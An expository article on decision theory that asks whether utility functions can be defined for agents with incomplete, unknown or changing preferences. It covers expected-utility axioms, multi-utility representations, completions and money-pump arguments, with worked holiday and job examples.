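# Whether a utility function can be defined for agents with incomplete, unknown or changing preferences

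## What a utility function is and how preferences can fail to fix one

In economics and decision theory, a utility function u assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes an agent likes more. The agent is usually a person but can be anything that deliberates and acts. Economists use utility functions to explain and predict choices, and philosophers use them to work out what a rational person ought to choose. When the results of options are uncertain, the standard theory ranks the options by expected utility, which is the average of the possible utilities weighted by their probabilities. An option that yields outcomes x₁, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ has expected utility p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

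Buchak's *Decision Theory* traces the idea of a utility function to Daniel Bernoulli, who proposed in 1738 that the satisfaction money brings grows with the logarithm of a person's wealth, so that the same sum matters less to the rich. Bernoulli gave everyone the same function. If utility varies from person to person, we need a way to discover each person's function, and it is not clear that people can do this by introspection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), Vilfredo Pareto argued in 1909 that since nobody could accurately measure quantities of pleasure, social scientists should confine themselves to the order in which people rank things. Preference then became the basic notion, and numerical utilities had to be derived from it. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved when this is possible.

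### The four conditions and the theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern start from a preference relation, written A ≽ B when an agent likes A at least as much as B. She strictly prefers A to B (A ≻ B) when A ≽ B holds but B ≽ A does not, and she is indifferent between them (A ∼ B) when both hold. The options are lotteries. The lottery pA + (1 − p)B yields A with probability p and B otherwise, and a sure outcome is a lottery with a single prize. They place four conditions, or axioms, on the relation.

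- Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A. The agent prefers one of the two or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Continuity: if A ≽ B ≽ C, there is some probability p for which pA + (1 − p)C ∼ B. Some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the thing in the middle.
- Independence: for any C and any p above 0, A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C. Mixing the same third prize into both options, with the same probability, leaves the preference between them as it was.

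The theorem also assumes that the agent ranks every mixture of the lotteries on offer, and that she is indifferent between a lottery over lotteries and the simple lottery with the same overall chances of each outcome. Hausman points out in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* that the second assumption rules out a taste for gambling itself.

Given a finite set of outcomes, an agent's preferences meet the four conditions if and only if there is a function u such that she likes one lottery at least as much as another exactly when the first has at least as high an expected utility. Any such function can be turned into any other by multiplying it by a positive number and adding a constant.

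An agent has a utility function in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense only if her preferences meet all four conditions, including completeness. The function assigns each lottery a number, and of any two numbers, one is at least as large as the other, so she must either prefer one of any two lotteries or be indifferent between them. A real agent who finds even one pair incomparable, neither preferring one nor being indifferent, therefore has no such function.

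Even people who can rank all their options may have firm preferences that no utility function fits. The French economist Maurice Allais described such preferences in the 1950s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives a version in which one ticket is drawn from a hundred. Many people prefer a sure $2,400 to a lottery in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. The same people prefer 33 tickets paying $2,500 to 34 tickets paying $2,400, when all the other tickets pay nothing. In the first choice, 66 tickets pay $2,400 under either option, so the preference requires 0.34u($2,400) to be greater than 0.33u($2,500) + 0.01u($0). In the second choice, 66 tickets pay nothing under either option, so the preference requires 0.34u($2,400) to be less than that same sum. No utility function can meet both requirements, because the two preferences together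 violate independence.

Continuity is also disputed, because many people feel that no chance of death, however small, is worth taking for $10. The reply in the encyclopedia is that the same people would take a small risk of death by crossing a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped.

### Building a utility function by hand

Suppose that Nora meets all four conditions and ranks a week at the coast above a week in the mountains, and both above a week at home. We can set the utility of the worst outcome, u(home), to 0 and that of the best, u(coast), to 1. To find u(mountains), we offer to swap her a sure week in the mountains for a lottery that gives the coast with probability p and home otherwise. She refuses at p = 0.5 and accepts at p = 0.9. Continuity guarantees that she is indifferent at some value of p. If that value is 0.7, then u(mountains) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

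The number also determines Nora's preferences in choices she has never considered. One such choice is between an even chance of the mountains or home and a lottery with a 0.4 chance of the coast and a 0.6 chance of home. By independence, she can replace the mountains in the first option with the lottery she finds equally good, which gives her a 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 chance of the coast, and home otherwise. She must then prefer the second option, because it gives her a larger chance of the coast. The general proof of the theorem uses the same method. It converts every lottery into one between the best and worst outcomes, then ranks the lotteries by their chance of the best.

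The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. Multiplying every number by 10 and adding 20 gives home 20, the mountains 27 and the coast 30. These numbers represent Nora's preferences equally well, so only what is true on both scales is a fact about her preferences.

| Statement | Scale 0, 0.7, 1 | Scale 20, 27, 30 | Meaningful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora likes the coast more than the mountains | 1 > 0.7 | 30 > 27 | Yes |
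| Going from home to the mountains is a bigger gain than going from the mountains to the coast | 0.7 against 0.3 | 7 against 3 | Yes |
| The coast is worth over 40% more than the mountains | 1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.43 | 30 ÷ 27 ≈ 1.11 | No |
| A week at home is worth nothing | 0 | 20 | No |

Celsius and Fahrenheit similarly have different zeros and degrees of different sizes, but they agree on which of two rises in temperature is larger. Comparisons of utility between people fail for a similar reason. A second traveller could share Nora's ranking and her 0.7 but think the coast only the least bad option, while Nora thinks it wonderful. Their preferences over lotteries would be the same despite this difference.

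### Two readings of utility

Decision theorists accept the theorem but disagree about what the numbers represent. On the summary reading, a utility function is only shorthand for a preference relation. Pettigrew, in *Transformative experience and decision theory*, calls this the preference-first conception. On this reading, Nora has her utilities because she has her preferences, so she cannot cite the utilities to justify the preferences. On the mental-state reading, utility measures something in her mind, such as the strength of her desires, which helps to cause her preferences and can also justify them. Pettigrew observes that people asked to justify a preference do appeal to how much they value the outcomes and how likely they think them.

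Buchak distinguishes two questions: whether preferences define utility or are only evidence of it, and whether utility is psychologically real. These questions are separate, so there are positions in between. Functionalists, for example, hold that utility is a real mental quantity partly defined by its role in preferences.

If a utility function only summarises preferences, whether an agent's preferences can have gaps depends on what a preference is. Some economists define preference by choice, following a proposal that Paul Samuelson made in 1938. A woman with one job offer in Leeds and another in Lyon will take one of them or let both lapse, and whatever she does counts as what she preferred. Her preferences are then complete by definition, which is no evidence that she ever managed to compare the jobs. Hausman rejects this definition because choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences.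 Romeo could have eloped with Juliet, but he takes poison because he wrongly believes she is dead, so his choice doesn't show that he preferred death to eloping. Most philosophers treat a preference as a judgement that one option is better than another, and a person can easily lack such a judgement. If utility only summarises these judgements, an agent with a gap in them has no single utility function, because there is nothing beyond the judgements that could fill the gap.

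On the mental-state reading, preferences are only evidence of utility, so an agent can have a utility function and fail to act on it. The woman with two offers may have desires of definite strength but have failed to apply them to the choice. But expected utility theory needs desires structured so that each outcome can be assigned a number, as Buchak notes, and the desires to live near her parents and to have better work may not be structured that way.

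The dispute continues. Okasha (2016), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, argues that the mental-state reading is better for describing what people do, but that a theory of what they ought to do needs the summary reading. Dietrich and List (2012) argue that mental states in economics are as real as electrons, which scientists also cannot observe directly. Thoma (2021), in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, disagrees, arguing that even someone who wants to explain choices in everyday psychological terms should interpret the preferences in decision models behaviourally. The definition by choice is the least informative of these views for agents who cannot rank their options, because it settles the question by definition, without examining the agent.

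### Four conditions that look alike

People say "I don't know which I want" in very different situations, and the differences affect whether a utility function exists.

A person may have no ranking of two options. Suppose the woman with the two job offers has studied both carefully and neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them. If she were indifferent, another £500 a year in Lyon would make her prefer that job. If the extra £500 doesn't settle the choice, the jobs are incomparable to her. Some gaps like this could be filled by more than one ranking, and nothing yet determines which. Others may never be filled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of someone who cannot say whether the death of two acquaintances would be worse than the death of one friend. The same encyclopedia's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists goods that can't be measured on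 a common scale among the four major challenges to expected utility theory.

In other cases, a ranking exists but somebody does not know it. Pettigrew has never eaten Vegemite, a salty yeast spread, and cannot tell how much he would value it on toast. He treats this as ordinary uncertainty about which of several possible utility functions is his, and thinks he can gather evidence on the question. An observer can also be ignorant of preferences that the agent knows. A colleague choosing a leaving present, for example, may not know whether the recipient prefers wine or books. Pettigrew's approach assumes that there is a fact to be uncertain about. With Vegemite, one bite will probably settle it. With the two jobs, further reflection might uncover a ranking or might find none, and an observer may be unable to tell which is the case for a long time.

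A ranking can also change. A man who values evenings with friends above evenings with family adopts a child, and a year later he values them the other way round. At each date his preferences may be complete and consistent. But many apparent changes have another explanation. Someone who wants coffee at breakfast and beer after mowing the lawn has not changed her mind, because "beer" does not fully describe what she is ranking. In Hausman's view, the description has to include everything that matters to her. A woman who gives up strawberry ice cream after reading that it has caused an outbreak of *E. coli* has learned something about the ice cream, but she may care about taste and health just as she did before.

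Finally, a person's preference may depend on how the options are described. A shopper picks mince over chicken when the mince is labelled "80% lean", but chicken over mince when it is labelled "20% fat". She chooses without hesitation, her tastes have not changed, and the meat is the same. One could restore consistency by treating the mince as a different product under each label, but the same method would make any behaviour consistent. Hausman shows that it can remove even a cycle, in which Jack prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. If the first x is redescribed as "x when the alternative is y" and the last as "x when the alternative is z", they count as different options and Jack no longer violates transitivity. To block this, the philosopher John Broome proposed distinguishing outcomes only where they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. A difference in labels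 hardly qualifies, though applying the rule requires a prior view of which preferences are rational.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions include nothing about time or how the options are worded. Their theorem takes one preference relation as given, and economists also assume, usually without saying so, that this relation is stable and does not depend on how the options are framed. Hausman thinks the framing assumption is hardly tenable, even as an extreme idealisation.

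### Three senses of "defined"

Asking whether an agent's utility function is defined can mean asking whether one exists, whether it is unique up to rescaling, or whether anyone can recover it from evidence. Under the theorem, the first two hold together, but where the theorem doesn't apply, a utility function can exist without being unique in this sense.

Often, more than one utility function represents the same preferences. Suppose an agent ranks only sure outcomes and no lotteries. Hausman pictures such a ranking as a list on lined paper, with better things on higher rows. Any numbers that rise with the rows will represent the list, so they can't be used to weigh risks. For example, suppose one 50-50 gamble is between outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another is between outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, which favours the first gamble. If the outcome numbered 5 is the best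 of all, renumbering it 10 leaves the list in the same order, but the averages become 3 and 5, which favours the second gamble. If the preferences have a gap, no single function can represent them, although a set of functions may.

Recovering a utility function from someone's answers is harder still. Suppose Nora answers only two questions, refusing the lottery at a 0.65 chance of the coast and accepting it at 0.75. Her utility for the mountains lies between those figures, and only further questions can narrow the range. She also has to believe the stated chances. If she thinks the organiser is lying, her answers reflect her suspicion as well as her tastes. Hausman argues that inferring either beliefs or preferences from choices requires assumptions about the other. The statistician Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that preferences can fix a probability function and a utility function together,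 but his conditions also require a complete and transitive ranking. Measuring utility through interviews introduces further biases.

The four conditions affect these three things differently. If the woman with the two offers has no ranking, no utility function exists for her, and better questions will not help. The man who has never tasted Vegemite may have a utility function, unique up to rescaling, that nobody can yet recover. The adoptive father has one function before the adoption and another after, so an interviewer who pools his answers from both years may recover a function that was never his. An interviewer who always shows the shopper the same label could get consistent answers and compute a utility function from them, and the problem would appear only when someone changed the label.

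## Theorems that replace one utility function with a set

Von Neumann and Morgenstern doubted the completeness condition that their own theorem needs. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, quote them as finding it "very dubious" that this idealisation is appropriate or even convenient. Von Neumann and Morgenstern also saw that a theory without completeness was possible and would give each option a list of numbers instead of one, a "many-dimensional vector concept of utility". They thought this more complicated and less satisfactory and left it undeveloped. Economists did not work it out fully until the turn of the 21st century.

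### One function that respects every preference

Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, kept a single utility function but required less of it. He thought none of the conditions of expected utility theory described people accurately, and he found completeness hard to accept even as a standard of rationality. He looked for a function u with two properties.

- If the agent strictly prefers A to B, then A has the higher expected utility.
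- If the agent is indifferent between A and B, then they have equal expected utility.

Neither property holds in reverse, so we can call u a one-way utility. A may have a higher expected utility than B even though the agent finds the two incomparable.

Suppose Omar, like Nora, ranks a week at the coast above a week in the mountains, and both above a week at home. Write L(p) for the lottery that gives the coast with probability p and home otherwise. Omar prefers the mountains to L(p) when p is 0.3 or less, and prefers L(p) to the mountains when p is 0.6 or more. When p is between 0.3 and 0.6, he neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. If we set u(home) to 0 and u(coast) to 1, then u(mountains) = 0.45 completes a one-way utility for him, since 0.45 is between 0.3 and 0.6.

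If Omar always takes the option with the highest expected utility under this function, he never passes over something he prefers. Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, traces this merit back to Aumann. But nobody could infer Omar's preferences from the function. It implies that he prefers the mountains to L(0.4) and is indifferent between the mountains and L(0.45), but neither is true. We could equally have chosen 0.35 or 0.58 instead of 0.45, which would have implied different preferences.

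In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom: A Correction*, Aumann (1964) reported that his Theorem B was false as stated. The theorem is true if finitely many linear functions define the preferences, or if a stronger continuity condition replaces the original one. Another theorem in the paper needed a corresponding change, and *Econometrica* published *Another corrigendum to utility theory without the completeness axiom* in 2019. Without completeness, a good deal depends on which continuity condition one assumes, even though the choice looks like a technicality when preferences are complete.

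One-way utilities can also exist for options that are not lotteries. In *Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences* (2021, revised August 2026), Gorno and Monteiro established exactly when they do. If the options are finite in number or can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, the only requirement is that no chain of weak preferences leads from an option back to itself with a strict preference along the way. Gaps in preferences do not by themselves violate this requirement, though some complete preferences violate it. For example, suppose each cup of coffee in a series has one more grain of sugar than the last, and someone who cannot taste a single grain is indifferent between each cup and the next but prefers the first cup to the thousandth. No function can respect all her preferences. For larger collections of options, Gorno and Monteiro need a further condition that limits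 how finely strict preferences divide them.

### The multi-utility theorem

To recover the preferences as well as respect them, we need more than one function. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, represent an agent by a set U of utility functions such that

A ≽ B if and only if every u in U gives A at least as much expected utility as B.

The agent strictly prefers A to B if every function ranks A at least as high as B and at least one ranks it higher. She is indifferent if every function ranks them equally. A and B are incomparable if one function ranks A higher and another ranks B higher. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026), which applies the model to a group of individuals and a planner, describes someone who finds two options incomparable as reserving judgment.

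The theorem keeps transitivity and independence, drops completeness, and uses a different continuity condition. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, as given in the previous section, requires some lottery between the coast and home to be exactly as good as the mountains, and for Omar there is none. That version of continuity implies some completeness. Dubra and colleagues instead assume that if each lottery in one sequence is at least as good as its partner in another, and the first sequence approaches A while the second approaches B, then A is at least as good as B. They proved that preferences meet these conditions if and only if such a set U exists. Their proof covers any finite collection of outcomes, as well as sums of money between two fixed limits, but not unbounded sums.

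The proof is geometrical. Think of swapping one lottery for another as a change in the chances of each outcome. Swapping L(0.5) for the mountains lowers the chance of the coast by 0.5, lowers the chance of home by 0.5 and raises the chance of the mountains by 1. Independence implies that only the direction of a change matters, and not its size or the lottery one starts from. To see this, suppose that R ≽ S, and that moving from B to A changes the chances in the same direction as moving from S to R, so that A − B = λ(R − S) for some positive number λ. Rearranging gives A + λS = B + λR. Dividing by 1 + λ turns each side into a lottery:

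A/(1 + λ) + λS/(1 + λ) = B/(1 + λ) + λR/(1 + λ).

By independence, replacing R with S makes the right-hand side no better. So A mixed with S is at least as good as B mixed with S in the same proportion. Removing S from both gives A ≽ B.

We can therefore collect all the directions of change that the agent finds at least acceptable. If two changes are acceptable, so are their sum and any positive multiple of either. The directions form a cone, a shape that spreads outwards from a point, and the continuity condition ensures that the cone includes its boundary. By a standard theorem, for any direction outside the cone, there is a flat surface through the point with the whole cone on one side and that direction on the other. Each surface corresponds to a list of weights, one for each outcome, and this list is a utility function. A change is acceptable to the agent exactly when it doesn't lower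 expected utility under any of these functions, so the set of functions fully represents the agent's original preferences.

Omar's preferences can be drawn on a sheet of paper. Let a be the change in the chance of the coast and b the change in the chance of the mountains. He finds a change acceptable when a + 0.3b and a + 0.6b are both at least 0, so the acceptable changes form a wedge between two lines. If his preferences had no gaps, then for every change, he would find either it or its opposite acceptable. The wedge would widen to half the sheet, bounded by a single line. That line corresponds to a single utility function, which is von Neumann and Morgenstern's result.

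### In what sense the set is unique

The two edges of Omar's wedge correspond to two utility functions, one giving the mountains 0.3 and the other 0.6. These two are enough to represent his preferences. Adding the functions between them changes nothing, because if A does at least as well as B under both, it also does at least as well under any average of the two.

Dubra and colleagues showed when two sets of utility functions represent the same preferences. Adding positive multiples of a set's functions, sums of them, versions shifted by a constant, or limits of sequences of them doesn't change the preferences the set represents. Adding all such functions produces the largest set that represents those preferences, and two sets represent the same preferences if and only if they produce the same largest set. When a set contains just one function that isn't constant, this is the familiar rule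 that utility is unique up to rescaling. McCarthy and colleagues proved a more abstract version that does not require the options to be lotteries.

If we fix home at 0 and the coast at 1, the largest set gives the mountains every utility from 0.3 to 0.6 and no others. Those limits are as much a fact about Omar as 0.7 is about Nora. The number of functions is not, because a set of two and an infinite set can represent his preferences equally well. So the theorem doesn't show that Omar contains two selves, or any other number. The same mathematics does describe groups, however. A committee that prefers A to B only when no member objects and at least one is in favour has preferences of exactly this form.

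Some comparisons of strength also remain meaningful. For Nora, it was meaningful to say that going from home to the mountains is a bigger gain than going from the mountains to the coast. For Omar, the first gain is 0.3 and the second 0.7 at one end of the set, but they are 0.6 and 0.4 at the other, so there is no fact about which is bigger. If his utility for the mountains had ranged from 0.55 to 0.7, the first gain would have been bigger under every function in the set, and the comparison would have been as meaningful for him as for Nora.

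A function with u(mountains) = 0.3 ranks the mountains equal to L(0.3), though Omar strictly prefers the mountains. Evren points out that Dubra and colleagues' sets typically contain functions like this, which turn some strict preferences into ties. He proved a rival theorem, under a different continuity condition, in which every function preserves all strict preferences. On his approach, Omar would prefer the mountains to L(0.3) only if every function ranked them strictly higher, so the two would be incomparable. An interviewer could not measure the difference between the two treatments, since they differ only at the exact boundary.

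A weaker continuity condition, which considers only mixtures along a line between two lotteries, guarantees a representing set when there are finitely many outcomes, as when someone chooses among three holidays. McCarthy and colleagues used elaborate counterexamples to prove that it does not when there are infinitely many. Some preferences satisfy both independence and this condition, but no set of utility functions represents them. When they wrote, it was still an open question whether a condition of intermediate strength would be enough for Dubra and colleagues' theorem.

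### The small-improvement test

Omar has no preference between the mountains and L(0.5). To check whether he is indifferent, we can improve one option slightly, as with the extra £500 a year for the job in Lyon. Suppose we add breakfast to the mountain holiday, and he prefers it that way. If he was indifferent between the original options, transitivity implies that he prefers the mountains with breakfast to L(0.5).

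Suppose breakfast adds 0.02 to the utility of the mountains under every function in the set. The table compares several options with L(0.5), whose expected utility is 0.5 under every function.

| Option | Expected utility across the set | Omar's attitude, compared with L(0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Mountains | 0.30 to 0.60 | Incomparable |
| Mountains with breakfast | 0.32 to 0.62 | Incomparable |
| Mountains with extras worth 0.2 | 0.50 to 0.80 | Prefers this option |
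| Even chance of coast or mountains | 0.65 to 0.80 | Prefers this option |
| Even chance of mountains or home | 0.15 to 0.30 | Prefers L(0.5) |

The size of the improvement needed to produce a preference shows how wide the gap is. Omar needs extras worth 0.2 before he prefers the mountains, and the chance of the coast has to rise by 0.1, from 0.5 to 0.6, before he prefers the lottery. These add up to 0.3, the width of his range. If he were indifferent, the smallest improvement to either option would be enough.

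The table also shows that a set of functions contains more information than a range of values for each outcome. Every function in the set gives the mountain holiday with breakfast 0.02 more than the one without, so Omar prefers the one with breakfast. From the ranges alone, which overlap almost entirely, the two holidays might seem incomparable. Evren discusses a theory by Manzini and Mariotti that represents each option by an interval, and it has consequences that expected utility theorists would not welcome, including failures of independence.

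The test can be applied to people's choices as well as to what they report. Suppose Omar holds a voucher for the mountains and freely swaps it for L(0.5), and on another occasion freely swaps back. He seems to prefer neither. If he then holds L(0.5) and declines to swap it for the mountains with breakfast, indifference cannot explain his choices. It takes several choices to reveal a gap in his preferences, and they can do so only if his tastes stay the same throughout and he notices the improvement.

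The test does not distinguish a gap from ignorance. Someone whose true utility for the mountains is 0.45, but who knows only that it lies between 0.3 and 0.6, could hesitate over the same offers as Omar. In Pettigrew's example of untasted Vegemite, tasting it would narrow the range. If Omar has been to the mountains many times and still hesitates, a gap is the more likely explanation.

### When the probabilities are uncertain too

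So far the lotteries have had stated probabilities. Most real choices do not, and people can then have gaps in their beliefs as well as in their tastes. In work circulated in 1986 and published in 2002, the economist Truman Bewley described an agent with gaps only in its beliefs. The agent has one utility function and a set of probability distributions. It likes one option at least as much as another if the first option's expected utility is at least as high as the second's under every distribution in the set (Nakamura and Yanagita 2025, *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity*).

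Suppose a voucher gives a week at the coast if a ferry strike ends by June, and a week at home otherwise. Nora thinks the chance of the strike ending by then is between 0.3 and 0.6 and cannot be more precise. She therefore cannot compare the voucher with L(p) for any p strictly between those numbers, just as Omar cannot compare the mountains with them. An observer who saw only these comparisons could not tell that her gap comes from belief and his from taste. To find out, the observer has to ask about options whose only uncertainty is in stated chances. Nora can rank all of those, while Omar still cannot choose between the mountains and L(0.5).

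Ok, Ortoleva and Riella (2012), in *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty*, made this distinction precise. They set out conditions for an agent to have one probability distribution and a set of utility functions, whereas Bewley's agent has one utility function and a set of probability distributions. They then showed that, given independence and continuity, a limited form of completeness holds exactly when the agent is one of these two types, so the agent may be indecisive in beliefs or in tastes, but not in both.

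Many people are surely indecisive in both their beliefs and their tastes. Galaabaatar and Karni (2013), in *Subjective Expected Utility With Incomplete Preferences*, gave two lists of conditions under which preferences correspond to a set of probability distributions together with a set of utility functions. It matters which probabilities are paired with which utilities. Suppose that Omar is torn between two outlooks, and that on both of them a week at the coast has a utility of 1 and a week at home has a utility of 0. On the first outlook, his football team has a 0.2 chance of winning the cup and a week in the mountains has a utility of 0.2. On the second, both numbers are 0.8. He can choose either a sure week in the mountains or a bet that gives him the coast if the team wins and home if it loses. The two options have the same expected utility on each outlook, 0.2 on the first and 0.8 on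 the second, so he is indifferent.

Now suppose that an analyst interviews him about the cup and about holidays separately, and pairs any probability with any utility. The analyst's set includes a 0.2 chance of winning paired with a utility of 0.8, and a 0.8 chance paired with a utility of 0.2. One pairing favours the mountains and the other favours the bet, so the analyst wrongly concludes that Omar finds them incomparable. Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, remarks that analysts often assess the two separately, though no compelling set of conditions on preferences justifies the practice. Keeping track of which probability goes with which utility avoids the error.

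That approach makes the mathematics harder. The multi-utility theorem relies on the average of two utility functions being another utility function, but the average of two outlooks need not be another outlook. If we average the expected utilities on Omar's two outlooks, a week in the mountains if his team wins contributes (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8)/2 = 0.34, and a week at the coast if it wins contributes (0.2 + 0.8)/2 = 0.5. The mountains are then worth 0.34/0.5 = 0.68 on a scale where the coast is worth 1. If his team loses, they are worth 0.16/0.5 = 0.32. The average preserves everything the two outlooks agree on, but it describes a man who values mountain holidays about twice as much when his team wins the cup.

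Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (1995) had already met this problem in *A Representation of Partially Ordered Preferences*. They proved that preferences satisfying their conditions correspond to a set of pairs, each with a probability distribution and a utility function, but the utilities are only almost independent of which event occurs. Nau showed that the usual condition that tastes do not depend on events guarantees full independence for at least one member of the set, but not for all of them. A stronger version of the condition guarantees it for every member, although the set may then fall into disconnected pieces.

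Nau adds that even with complete preferences, the line between belief and taste is partly a convention. If someone bets heavily on a team, she may think it will probably win, or she may enjoy money more after a win, and an observer can't tell which from her bets alone. So an observer who infers a set of probability-utility pairs from someone's choices has to assume something about how that person's tastes work in order to separate the probabilities from the utilities.

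### Filling the gaps

A set of utility functions describes incomplete preferences exactly, but it does not give each option a single number. Comparing two options may require checking many functions, and Evren notes that the set can be infinite even with finitely many outcomes. When the functions disagree, the theory ranks neither option above the other, and a rule for choosing between them needs some further principle.

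Nakamura and Yanagita discuss a model by Lehrer and Teper that relaxes the requirement of unanimity, so that one option is at least as good as another if at least one member of the set favours it. This rule makes preferences complete but not transitive. If it were applied to utilities, Omar would count as indifferent between the mountains and L(0.5), and between L(0.5) and the mountains with breakfast, but he would still prefer the mountains with breakfast to the mountains without it, so, like the coffee drinker, he would not have even a one-way utility.

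Nakamura and Yanagita also study rules that lie between the two. They imagine an agent with several selves, each with its own set of probability distributions. She may accept that one option is at least as good as another when some self judges it so under all its distributions, or when every self judges it so under at least one of its own. If meeting either condition is enough, her preferences are complete. If both are required, her preferences satisfy a weak form of transitivity, which stops her from reversing her ranking of two sure prospects by way of an uncertain one. Completeness therefore calls for a more permissive rule than transitivity does.

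The other way to restore completeness is to keep all the existing preferences and add new ones until no gaps remain. Economists call the result a completion. Dubra and colleagues showed that under their conditions there is always a completion that fits expected utility theory. Adding up suitably weighted functions from the set produces a one-way utility, which ranks everything. For Omar, weighting the functions with values 0.3 and 0.6 equally gives the mountains 0.45, and unequal weights can produce any other number between the two. He would prefer L(0.5) to the mountains if their value were 0.4, and the mountains to L(0.5) if it were 0.55. He has no reason, based on his existing preferences, to pick one completion over the other.

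Completions do not have to fit expected utility theory. Suppose the woman with offers in Leeds and Lyon cares about being near her parents and about the quality of her work. One utility function scores the options by closeness to her parents and the other by quality of work. She prefers one option to another only when it is at least as good on both and better on one.

| Option | Parents | Work |
|---|---|---|
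| Leeds | 1 | 0 |
| Lyon | 0 | 1 |
| A third job, in Paris | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| A coin toss between Leeds and Lyon | 0.5 | 0.5 |

She can't compare any two of the three jobs, but she prefers the coin toss to Paris. If she fills the gaps in her preferences by giving the two scores fixed weights that add up to 1, either Leeds or Lyon scores at least 0.5, so Paris never comes first. If she is cautious, she might instead rank each option by its lower score and use the higher score to break ties. Paris then beats both Leeds and Lyon. Both methods keep every preference she started with, but the cautious method violates independence, because it makes her indifferent between Leeds and Lyon but makes her prefer a coin toss between them to either job.

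In *Revealed Convex Preference*, Quah and Tang (2026) worked out when the gaps in someone's known preferences can be filled so that the complete preference is convex. A preference is convex if, whenever A is at least as good as B, any mixture of the two is also at least as good as B. Both ways of filling the gaps in the job example produce convex preferences. Quah and Tang start from a list of known weak preferences and a list of known strict preferences. The list of weak preferences can include a whole incomplete ranking of the kind Dubra and colleagues describe, which Quah and Tang interpret as the preferences the person is confident about.

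Their test examines finite menus of options. A convex preference must rank every mixture of a menu's options at least as high as the worst option on the menu. It must also rank at least that high anything the person is known to like at least as much as one of those mixtures. If every option on the menu is known to be strictly better than something in this collection, none of them can be the worst, so no convex completion exists. Checking every menu is impractical for large datasets, since even 20 options that are each known to be strictly better than something form over a million menus. Quah and Tang's procedure needs at most 20 checks in that case, because it works through a shrinking sequence of menus.

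Suppose that the woman, when pressed, strictly prefers both Leeds and Lyon to the coin toss, perhaps because she dislikes leaving such a decision to chance. The menu of Leeds and Lyon fails the test, because a convex preference would rank the toss at least as high as the worse of the two, or at least as high as both if they tie. Neither fixed weights nor the cautious rule can describe how she filled the gaps in her preferences. She may still have a complete and transitive ranking of all four options, with Leeds first, Lyon second, the coin toss third and Paris last.

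## Whether rational agents must have complete preferences

A set of utility functions can describe Omar's preferences exactly, including the gaps, but this doesn't show that the gaps are rational. If rationality required complete preferences, the gaps would be mistakes for him to correct, and the single utility function would remain the standard for rational agents. The best-known argument for this requirement is that someone could strip an agent with gaps of things it values through trades it freely accepts.

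### Money pumps

The most discussed argument of this kind concerns preferences that run in a circle. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes a job candidate who prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 to a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant post, and the full professorship to the associate post. She holds a contract for the full professorship. The dean lets her swap it for the assistant post, then swap that for the associate post, and then swap that for the full professorship, charging her $20 each time. She now has the contract she started with and $60 less, and the dean can offer her the same trades again.

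A candidate who knew the dean's plan could escape by backward induction, working out what she would do at the last offer and using that to decide about the earlier ones. Losing to someone who knows more than you do is no sign of irrationality, so Gustafsson counts a scheme only if the agent knows every offer in advance. He describes a scheme that still works under this condition. The dean first asks for $20 to leave the candidate alone with the full professorship. If she refuses, he offers the associate post, and if she refuses that too, he offers the assistant post. She would accept the assistant post if she reached that offer. Foreseeing this, she would accept the associate post, because she prefers it to the assistant post. Her choice when the dean asks for $20 is therefore between the full professorship less $20 and the associate post, and she pays. She could have kept the full professorship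 for nothing by refusing every offer.

Omar's preferences are incomplete but not cyclic. He prefers the mountains with breakfast (A+) to the mountains without (A), and he finds both incomparable with B, the lottery L(0.5) that gives an even chance of the coast or home. Suppose he holds a voucher for A+. He swaps it for B, since he doesn't prefer A+ to B. Then he swaps B for A, since he doesn't prefer B to A. He ends up with the trip he started with, minus the breakfast. The table shows how each swap changes his expected utility under the two functions at the edges of his set.

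| Swap | If the mountains are worth 0.3 | If the mountains are worth 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| A+ for B | +0.18 | −0.12 |
| B for A | −0.20 | +0.10 |
| Both together | −0.02 | −0.02 |

Each swap is an improvement under one of the functions, but the two together are a loss under every function in the set. *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* (Bales, Cohen and Handfield) describes a version that repeats. The agent swaps A for B, pays ten cents to improve B slightly, and swaps the improved B for A. It then has A again and ten cents less.

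### Schemes an agent may fall into and schemes it must fall into

Omar can lose his breakfast this way, but he could also refuse either swap without going against any of his preferences. Gustafsson calls a scheme forcing if rationality requires the agent to go along with it at every step, as it does when the dean asks for $20 at the start. The breakfast scheme is non-forcing. The other party also can't count on profiting from it, because Omar might accept B and then stop, leaving them with a holiday in exchange for a lottery ticket.

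Gustafsson nevertheless thinks the scheme reveals a mistake. He argues that making both swaps is irrational, so at least one of them must be. Swapping B for A is not irrational, because by then A+ is out of reach and Omar gives up nothing that he prefers to A. The mistake must therefore be swapping A+ for B. That swap is a mistake even if Omar goes on to keep B, since whether a choice is rational can't depend on what happens later. Gustafsson concludes that a rational agent won't give up a safe option for a further choice that could leave it with something worse but not with anything better.

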